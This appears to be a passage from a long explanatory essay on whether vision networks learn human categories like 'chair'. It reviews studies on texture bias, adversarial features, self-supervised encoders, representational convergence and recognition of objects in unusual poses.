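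When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1%, and for three other networks it ranged from 17% to 43%. A network that relies on texture might place a chair upholstered in fur closer to its examples of bears than to those of chairs.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Its rate of shape answers rose to 81%. The architecture hadn't changed, so the original bias towards texture must have come largely from the training pictures. Texture is often enough to identify the class in ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time on these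 photographs, compared with 10% on the repainted ones. The retrained ResNet-50 was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion except blurring, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on the ordinary ones restored the lost accuracy.

Later researchers have questioned how much of the original difference came from the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. The answer icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs. They shuffled the squares of a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt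 local shape as well, and smoothed surfaces to reduce texture. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that 20 people and three networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

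The basic network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a chair leg. With a modern training procedure, the same architecture came much closer to people, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest of the networks tested. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling adds false edges and some modern procedures also scramble or hide parts of the training pictures. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. It relied more on texture for satellite photographs and more on colour for medical images, so the results also depend on which features are informative in the data.

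Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made pictures that show either shape or texture as purely as possible, using classes such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, and recorded how high each network ranked the correct class among all its classes. By this measure, ResNet-50 had almost no bias toward either cue, while OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a network trained without labels, were biased toward shape. Networks that were better at recognising either cue also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs. But the new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, so it doesn't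 replace a test of which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

Recognising outlines is also different from recognising how the parts of an object fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested recognition of arrangement with sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scored only if it recognised both animals, and guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. The 86 networks ranged from almost no success to nearly human performance. A transformer trained on labels scored 24% on the anagrams, while SigLIP, a transformer trained on images with text, scored 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were about the same (76% and 75%). Training on repainted photographs, which had made a large difference in the test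 by Geirhos and colleagues, barely affected the anagram score.

How a model is trained therefore matters more than when it was made. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, but that guidance from language during training shifted them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes another way to do this, using training images that imitate how human eyesight develops from infancy. That study measured reliance on shape as a share of the answers, so Kim and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

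### Patterns that people don't see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that many of these mistakes, which researchers had often regarded as flukes, come from patterns that help to predict the class.

Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and assigned each class a wrong label by a fixed rule. If the rule turned "dog" into "cat", for example, they changed the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, every picture in the resulting training set still showed its original subject and had the wrong label. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary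 photographs with correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. To a person, the training images labelled "cat" looked like dogs, so the network must have learned to recognise real cats from the slight changes. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random instead of by a rule, the visible content no longer pointed consistently to the wrong class, and accuracy rose to 63.3%. Ordinary training gave 95.3%. With larger photographs from ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with labels chosen by the rule, 87.9% with random labels and 96.6% with ordinary training.

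Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Networks trained separately often learn the same ones, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that these features help predict the labels of natural images and aren't just accidents of one training set. People may miss them because human eyesight isn't sharp enough. But the paper also describes an experiment in which people could often guess the label a computer would give an adversarial picture, so some of the features may be at least partly visible.

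Non-robust features come from a mismatch between two measures of distance. Suppose a classifier uses two independent features. The first averages 1 for chairs and −1 for other things, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 for chairs and −0.1 for other things, but its variance is only 0.0025, which makes it the more reliable guide. If both features follow a normal distribution, the best classifier weights each one by its average for chairs divided by its variance:

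score = 1 × first feature + 40 × second feature

An average chair, at (1, 0.1), scores 5. Lowering the second feature by 0.2 brings the score down to −3, and the classifier no longer labels it a chair. Lowering the first feature by 0.2 brings the score down only to 4.8. The two changes are the same size by ordinary distance, but changing the second feature lowers the score 40 times as much.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that training on deliberately altered examples with their correct labels blends the two measures, so the classifier relies less on features like the second one. This can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the second feature was informative. The mismatch seems to be greatest in the early stages of vision. *MAME*, an experiment that used people's responses to explore which altered images look the same, found that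 networks matched people better on higher-level features than on low-level ones.

### Matching human judgements of similarity

Networks can also get the larger groupings wrong. In full neural collapse, all class averages are equally far apart, so a network trained on ImageNet would place thrones as far from folding chairs as from lizards. Practical networks needn't reach that state, but in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that one transformer trained as a classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

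Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to correct this with a large existing collection of human judgements. In 4.7 million trials, 12,340 people had looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers took a network that had already been trained, which they called the teacher, and adjusted its embeddings with the formula

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the old embedding, x′ is the new one, and W and b are learned. The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their new embeddings. For each set of three pictures, a softmax turns the three similarities into the probability that each pair belongs together. If the similarity is 2 for the throne and the folding chair, 1 for the throne and a lizard, and 0 for the folding chair and the lizard, the probability that the lizard is the odd one out is about 0.67.

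Training adjusted W and b until these probabilities matched people's answers, including how divided people were likely to be. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, so pictures that had been near neighbours mostly stayed so. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, usually two from one cluster of embeddings and one from another. They trained other networks to reproduce these labels.

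The change was largest for broad categories. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the classifier that had misplaced lizards agreed with people's majority choice 36% of the time before the extra training, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and 66% of the time afterwards. Individual people agreed with one another 62% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models from 2025, scored about the same as the best of the networks without this training, or slightly higher, but well below the adjusted networks.

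Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether a more human measure of similarity helps with new examples. They trained a simple classifier on each network's fixed embeddings, before and after the adjustment. With only one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved for every network when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same class, as if a program had learned "chair" from kitchen chairs and then had to recognise thrones. On a set of natural photographs chosen because networks often get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

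The labelled examples stayed the same in these comparisons. The classifiers did better on unfamiliar subgroups because the measure of similarity changed, which changed what counts as "near the examples" in step 4. But the improved measure came from millions of human judgements, so the networks didn't learn it from the labelled pictures alone.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that people's judgements contain mistakes and may differ between cultures, and that their method ignores context. The method gives each pair of pictures the same similarity for every purpose, whereas Goodman's pilot and passengers would sort the same suitcases differently.

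## Does a network need labels to find the category of chairs?

According to step 2 of the argument, a network learns the class "chair" only from labelled examples. To test this, an engineer can train a network on photographs without labels and check whether its embeddings group the chairs together. If they do, the network has learned to represent the class without labels, and someone only has to supply its name.

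In 2020, Battleday and colleagues found that embeddings from a network trained without labels did poorly at predicting how people sort photographs. Training methods have improved a lot since then.

### Learning from pieces of photographs

In self-supervised training, a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task generated from the data itself. DINO, a widely used method for images, takes several crops of each photograph, some covering most of the picture and others only a small part. One crop of a kitchen chair photograph might show the whole chair, and another a single leg on a patch of floor. Training pushes the network to give all the crops of one photograph similar outputs.

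Two copies of the network, called the teacher and the student, process the crops. Each copy turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of slots that have no names. If the teacher gives slot j the probability pⱼ for a large crop, and the student gives it qⱼ for a small crop, the loss is

loss = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

This is the usual loss for labelled training, with the teacher's output in place of the label. Suppose there are only two slots, the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is 0.55, and would fall to 0.33 if the student matched the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, while the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two copies could also match by giving the same output for every picture, so the method adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep them varied.

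This procedure never pairs one chair with another. Different chairs probably get similar outputs because their parts look alike. If the network has to give a leg nearly the same output as the chair it belongs to, and the legs of two chairs are hard to tell apart, the simplest solution is to give both chairs similar outputs. For the same reason, chairs can also get outputs similar to those of the tables beside them, so a network might still group chairs partly by the dining rooms they appear in.

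### Attaching the names afterwards

In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024), Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues built a classifier from two separate parts. One was an encoder, a network that turns pictures into embeddings. They used DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and left its weights fixed. The other, the visual memory, stored embeddings with their class names. To classify a new picture, the program computes its embedding, finds the most similar embeddings in the memory and chooses a class by a vote among their class names.

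Suppose the two nearest neighbours of a new picture are thrones and the next three are folding chairs. A simple count favours "folding chair" by three to two. Geirhos and colleagues instead gave each neighbour a weight that falls with its rank:

weight = 1 ÷ (2 + rank)

With ranks starting at 1, the thrones get 0.58 in total and the folding chairs 0.51, so the program answers "throne".

With the labelled ImageNet training photographs in the store, this program classified 83.6% of new ImageNet pictures correctly. Using the labels to train a final layer on the same encoder raised accuracy only slightly, to 86.3%. With one stored photograph for each of the 1,000 classes, accuracy was still 59%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A single photograph of a rocking chair contains little information about how rocking chairs vary, so the encoder must have supplied most of what the program needed to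 recognise other rocking chairs.

Geirhos and colleagues then added labelled pictures from 64 classes that ImageNet lacks. Without retraining, the program classified about 87% of new pictures from these classes correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. Removing a class only requires deleting its entries. But this doesn't change the encoder, so if the deleted pictures had also helped to train it, their influence there would remain.

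In another test, the store held 50 pictures of each of 9,999 species of plants and animals and none of one further species. The program couldn't name the missing species, but 35% of the time it picked a species from the same genus, which random guessing would almost never do. So the encoder had placed the missing species near its relatives without a stored example of it.

These results count against step 2 if it means that a network needs labels to learn which things belong together. Labels are still needed to name the classes and set the boundaries between them. For one picture, Geirhos and colleagues show five nearest neighbours that all look sensible but carry four different labels. ImageNet separates thrones from folding chairs, but labelling the stored examples of both as "chair" would merge the two classes without changing the encoder.

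The number of labelled pictures needed also depends on the encoder. The largest of three DINOv2 encoders needed about 70,000 stored pictures to reach the accuracy that the smallest reached with 1.28 million.

People may still have influenced the groupings by choosing the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues regard ImageNet's pictures as similar to DINOv2's training data, and ImageNet's creators found its pictures by searching for the names of its classes. Even after the names are deleted, the collection still reflects people's choice of objects.

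### An encoder that never trained on photographs

In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) removed this influence by training encoders on abstract patterns. Short computer programs generated the patterns, which contain coloured shapes and textures but no real objects. The researchers made the patterns more varied by using the colour regions of one as a stencil for combining two others. They trained the encoders with DINO's method and then, as Geirhos and colleagues had done, attached a store of labelled photographs.

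For comparison, they trained encoders of the same kind, also without labels, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet and on three collections with finer classes.

| Encoder's training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Generated patterns | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% |
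| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% |

For each collection, only the encoder changed from row to row. An untrained encoder scored 1.8% on ImageNet with the same labels, so the labelled store alone contributed very little. Training on patterns added 36 percentage points, more than half of the gain from training on ImageNet's own photographs. Grouping objects evidently depends partly on a general ability to process shapes and textures. For flowers and birds, training on patterns helped more than training on photographs of scenes.

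The comparison shows that a network can reproduce human categories to a considerable extent even when its encoder was trained without any photographs. It doesn't show that half of the category "chair" lies in general visual skill, because the encoder and the store only work together, so their contributions can't simply be added up, and the figures are averages over many classes.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the pattern-trained encoder separated a bicycle from its background quite well, but gave the centre of a wheel and its spokes very different embeddings. Encoders trained on photographs gave them similar ones. For a dial, the pattern-trained encoder treated the face and the hand as unrelated regions, and then retrieved a picture with similar-looking regions from the wrong class. It could make the same mistake with a chair that has a velvet seat and steel legs. A network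 can learn which parts regularly occur together from unlabelled photographs, but not from abstract patterns.

### Learning to approach chairs from a single chair

*Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (Lee, Mahmudova and Desingh, 2025) describes a four-legged robot trained to position itself precisely beside a chair. All 715 demonstrations used the same green chair. At each moment, the program compares pictures from the robot's cameras with pictures taken at the goal position and chooses a small step or turn.

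The robot stopped within 30 centimetres of the goal and within 8 degrees of the correct direction in 94% of trials with the green chair and 74.6% of trials with chairs that were not in the demonstrations. On an easier measure, which required the chair to appear in about the right place in the robot's view instead of an exact angle, the figures were 96.7% and 89.4%.

Lee and colleagues trained only the part of the robot's system that chooses movements, so the robot didn't learn what chairs look like from the green chair. A separate detector found the chair in each picture after the researchers typed in the object's name, and a fixed DINOv2 encoder supplied the embeddings. The main input to the trained part is a table of similarities between 64 regions of the current view and 64 regions of the goal view. This table depends on how far the two views are misaligned, and a red chair can produce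 much the same table as a green one.

When Lee and colleagues replaced the detector with a network that had to find the relevant regions itself, the robot failed every trial, even with the green chair. The original detector had learned from pictures paired with text. The study therefore shows that one example is enough to learn a behaviour towards chairs if other networks already pick out the chairs, but not that the robot could have formed the category from one chair, or without names.

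### Features inside a network

Neighbour voting shows that an encoder groups chairs together, but not which internal features are responsible. The grouping might come from a single neuron that responds to chairs however they appear. In 2021, OpenAI researchers described a neuron in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Some of this generality is possible without words. The DINOv2 program of Geirhos and colleagues, with only ImageNet photographs in its store, classified 61.5% of sketches correctly.

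A neuron may respond to chairs without affecting whether the network outputs "chair". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) therefore proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the part must eliminate or change the network's abilities that depend on the concept.

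Freiesleben applies these tests to network dissection, a method from 2017 that looks for neurons or groups of neurons matching human concepts. People first mark the pixels that show, say, an aeroplane. The researchers then find the pixels where a unit is most active, and divide the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. They counted a score of 4% as a match. If the two regions cover 100 pixels each, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, since 8 ÷ 192 is 4.2%. Even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%, and in one network, up to 37 units matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is very weak.

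Concepts may instead be spread over many units. To look for a concept, researchers can collect a network's embeddings of pictures with and without some feature, find the direction that best separates the two groups, and check whether moving an embedding in that direction changes the network's answer. One such test showed that a classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines. But the direction depends on which pictures are used. If the only orange things in the collection are basketballs, a direction that seems to stand for "basketball" may stand for "orange".

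Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether such a direction from one network has the same effect in another. For each word, they calculated the direction in a middle layer that most increases a network's tendency to output that word. They took the directions for "elephant" and "dog" from Llama 3.1, a model trained only on text, and subtracted one from the other. They wanted to add the difference to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

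The two models use different internal coordinates, so Murphy and Brostow translated between them with a rotation, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words that did not include the test objects. When they added the rotated direction to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". They also placed two copies of a photograph side by side and changed the representation of only one half. Across several language models and pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL named the new object for that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with less than 0.1% without the change.

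The change also affected answers about visual attributes. When Murphy and Brostow asked about these without mentioning either object, 74% of the answers fitted the new object, compared with 6% before the change. This is much better evidence than a neuron that responds to dogs, because it shows that the direction can control the answer. Showing that the model normally relies on the direction would also require removing it.

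Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain why the directions matched. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained on photographs and numbered classes, without text. On average, a direction from a language model raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes.

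DINO encoders did not show this match, although their embeddings resembled those of language models in other ways. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the match requires training the network to produce a meaningful output, such as words or class numbers. If they are right, a network can group chairs without labels, but it develops a direction that works like the word "chair" only when its training includes names or something equivalent.

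### Do different networks find the same categories?

If networks trained on different data and tasks all arrived at the same groupings, the groupings would presumably reflect something in the world and not just somebody's labels. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks grow larger, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

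One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision network turned the pictures into embeddings, and a language model did the same for the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten nearest other pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with the vision networks.

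In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched images with text without any known pairs. In principle, this method could name a group of chair pictures without any labelled examples. But Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the experiments used collections limited to 100 classes, and they doubt that such results extend to realistic data.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the neighbour test with far more pictures and captions. A vision network and a language model shared on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 items, but 0.08 when there were 15 million. In such large collections, two vision networks or two language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. In a small collection, both kinds of network may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the vision network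 finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the agreement between vision and language networks stayed stable. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organize the details differently. The differences remained even with captions of several hundred words. A vision network and a language model might therefore both separate chairs from dogs, while one places a bar stool closer to an armchair and the other places it closer to a bar.

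Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to networks with longer embeddings, even if the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score, which favours networks with many layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole comparison many times and found a threshold that chance would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

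corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17.

After this correction, a standard measure of overall similarity no longer rose consistently with the size of the language model. Its correlation with the model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore think networks converge on which things are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

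*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The researchers joined all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length of links. They found that better models increasingly agreed on which items were linked, though much less on the lengths of the links. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the local one. They also found that the rise in overall similarity can survive the correction if researchers compare fixed layers instead of choosing the best pair of layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge as a whole.

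*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) presents a theorem about networks that learn separately from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. The networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and training treats the same states of that world as related in both. Ordinary language models don't train this way. When Balestriero and LeCun trained a text network with a method closer to these conditions, it agreed with vision networks more than a language model several hundred times its size did.

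Networks can also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights resembled one another even more than trained ones did, so some of the similarity comes from their shared design. Networks also learn from overlapping parts of the internet, where people chose what to photograph and how to describe it. Two networks that both group chairs together may have learned that habit from people. There is good evidence that networks share broad categories, but it doesn't show whether those categories would exist without people.

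### Concepts or stand-ins for concepts

Even if two networks had identical internal structures, it might be unclear what those structures represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose a feature responds to all chairs and also to some stools. It might represent chairs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "chair or stool" and make none. Finding the same feature in another network doesn't help decide between these interpretations. The paper suggests looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for.

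Freiesleben also judges whether someone has a concept by what they can do with it. Someone who has the concept of a chair can tell fairly well which things are chairs and can perform tasks that depend on the difference. By this standard, Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. Features learned for one task are often useful for another, which suggests that they aren't just accidents of one set of pictures. But adversarial examples show that networks also rely on patterns that people don't use. Freiesleben suspects that useful concepts of this kind far outnumber human ones.

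Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, prefers to say that networks have functional stand-ins for concepts. A stand-in has all the same effects as a concept within a given set of tasks, but its effects differ in at least one task outside that set. For example, a network might label chairs in photographs as well as a person does, but be unable to work out that someone could stand on one to change a light bulb.

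Boge accepts that animals can have concepts, so he doesn't require fluent speech. A grey parrot named Alex could say whether two unfamiliar objects differed in colour or in shape, which required him to distinguish the two properties and apply them to new things. Concepts can also gain new connections, as when a biology student who barely knows the word "epigenetics" gradually links it to diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise a single loss can develop this flexibility.

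The DINOv2 encoder weakens this argument a little. After training on one kind of task, it helped to sort ImageNet's classes, place unfamiliar species and guide a robot. However, engineers connected it to each of these tasks by adding a store or another network. Boge also expected that talk of concepts would be easier to defend for systems with several kinds of input. The experiment with Qwen3-VL fits this, since a direction for "elephant" taken from text changed the model's answers about a picture's visual attributes.

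Some stand-ins may not match any concept that people have. Boge names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Researchers often worry that networks succeed through a similar trick, but Boge's "actually smart Hans" is a network that succeeds because it has found a real and reliable pattern that people can't recognise. For example, AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in about two thirds of its test cases in 2020, but it didn't directly improve scientists' understanding of how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

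The same could be true of chairs. According to Step 1, nobody knows an adequate rule for the class, and this could remain true even if a network's weights contained one. The rule might depend on features that people have no words for, in which case researchers would have to judge it by testing the network on unfamiliar chairs.

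## What happens when familiar objects are shown in unfamiliar ways?

According to step 4, a network that learned "chair" from examples is reliable only on images similar to those examples. Researchers can test this by changing how members of a class appear. A network that labels upright chairs correctly but mislabels the same chairs lying on their sides fails as the argument predicts. Networks from the 2010s did badly on such tests. The best networks of 2025 did much better, although models from 2026 still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

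### New photographs of the same classes

For years, engineers had compared classifiers on one fixed set of ImageNet test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues changed that test as little as they could. They collected 10,000 new photographs, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, by repeating the original procedure. They searched the same photo-sharing website for pictures from about the same period, then paid online workers to pick out those that showed each class.

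Every network did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 photographs, luck could account for only about one point. Another possible explanation was that engineers had gradually tuned their networks to the old test photographs. In that case the newest networks, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Across all the networks, accuracy in per cent roughly followed a straight line:

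new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, scored 78.3% on the old photographs. This formula predicts that a model with that score will get 66.7% on the new ones, and ResNet-152 got 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how the workers chose the pictures. At least ten workers judged each candidate, so the researchers could calculate what share of them had picked it. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool, all with correct labels.

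| Average share of workers who picked each photograph | Average change from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Networks did better on photographs that more workers had accepted, much as people agree more about typical furniture than about bookends. But this can't fully explain why networks did worse on the new photographs, because workers had picked the original ones only 71% of the time, and networks did well on those. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is, so some of the new ones may have been less clear than their vote counts suggested. Recht and colleagues also suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

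In a similar test with small photographs in ten classes, people also classified the new pictures that were hardest for the networks, and their accuracy hardly changed. The new photographs would ordinarily be described as coming from the training distribution, but they differed from the training photographs in ways that affected the networks and not people. Step 4 therefore overstated how well networks of that period generalised, because they could lose a tenth of their accuracy on pictures that a person would have called near the examples.

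### Household objects in unusual positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied how objects appeared in photographs. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. For each photograph, a program chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A worker photographing a chair watched a phone animation of a box, its front and top marked, turning into the required position. The worker then carried the chair to the chosen room and turned it to match the box. Some workers propped objects up or held them in place.

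The workers never saw a picture of the object they were asked to find, so they photographed whatever they owned that fitted a word such as "chair". After removing unsuitable pictures, Barbu and colleagues had 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Many photographs were easy in other respects, since the object was usually in the middle of the picture and mostly uncovered.

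Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 labelled only 29% of these photographs correctly. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for rooms and camera angles. Accuracy mostly returned to its usual level when Barbu and colleagues counted only photographs taken in the more favourable conditions, so they concluded that the unusual conditions explained most of the drop.

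That conclusion is probably right, but the calculation exaggerates the effect. Each class had about 160 photographs spread over 50 rotations, so the best rotation for a class might depend on three or four pictures. Some rotations would score best by chance even if rotation made no difference.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained ResNet-152's final layer on some of their photographs. Eight labelled examples per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 examples raised it to 50%. On 11 other collections of photographs, eight examples per class had added about 37 points on average. Retraining the final layer doesn't change the embeddings, so if the earlier layers place an overturned chair among lampshades, a few more labels can't do much to separate them.

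Seven people named the objects in ObjectNet correctly about 95% of the time, though this figure is preliminary. Most of the pictures they consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the class or a view that hid the object's shape.

### Objects turned by computer

Photographs of real chairs always differ in more than one respect. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Strike (with) a Pose* by rendering detailed computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, against a plain grey background. A widely used ImageNet network recognised the objects in 83% of ordinary views. The researchers then showed each object at random rotations, positions and distances from the camera. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of these pictures.

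Many of the objects were far from the camera and so looked small, and most correct answers came from objects close to it, so the 97% error rate can't be attributed to rotation alone. Even so, turning an object about eight degrees from a pose the network had recognised could be enough to cause a mistake.

Alcorn and colleagues next added pictures of the 30 objects in odd poses to the training set of an older network. Its error rate on new odd poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, which it had not seen in training, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned, for instance, what one fire engine looks like from below, but this barely helped it recognise another. Someone who had learned how rotation changes the appearance of solid things would do much better. Thirty objects may have been too few to learn that from.

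### People and networks on the same pictures

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and networks the same test. They showed computer models of 51 objects, each upright and in two unusual rotations. Every picture came with two possible names, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick" for a stretcher, so guessing would be right half the time.

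Twelve people with unlimited viewing time got 98% of the upright objects and 98.9% of the rotated ones right. They looked for about two seconds on average. Five leading vision networks averaged 99.6% on the upright objects but 67.1% on the rotated ones, about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to find rotations, and nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test were ones it had misclassified. The five networks scored 54% on those pictures and 80% on the others. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random rotations, so the main result overstates how often a good network would fail on a knocked-over chair. Even on the pictures that EfficientNet got right, though, people did better than the networks, with almost perfect scores.

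People also made more mistakes when they had less time. Ollikka and colleagues showed some pictures for 40 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured squares that interrupt further processing in the brain. Accuracy fell to 90.2% for upright objects and 69.8% for rotated ones, compared with 88.4% for rotated objects shown for 150 milliseconds. The extra time may allow signals to pass back and forth between areas of the brain or, with longer viewing, allow the eyes to move over the object. The five networks, by contrast, perform the same series of calculations for every picture, however difficult it is.

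A person who glimpses a rotated object and a network might therefore seem to fail in the same way. To check, Ollikka and colleagues calculated how often two observers were both right or both wrong about the same picture, and corrected for chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right 70% of the time, they will agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the pictures. If they agree on 79%, their error consistency is 0.21 ÷ 0.42, or 0.5. The networks shared their mistakes with one another much more than with people. All five took the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people saw from its overall structure that it couldn't be one. People who only glimpsed a jellyfish often took it for a lampshade, but the networks identified it by the pattern on its surface.

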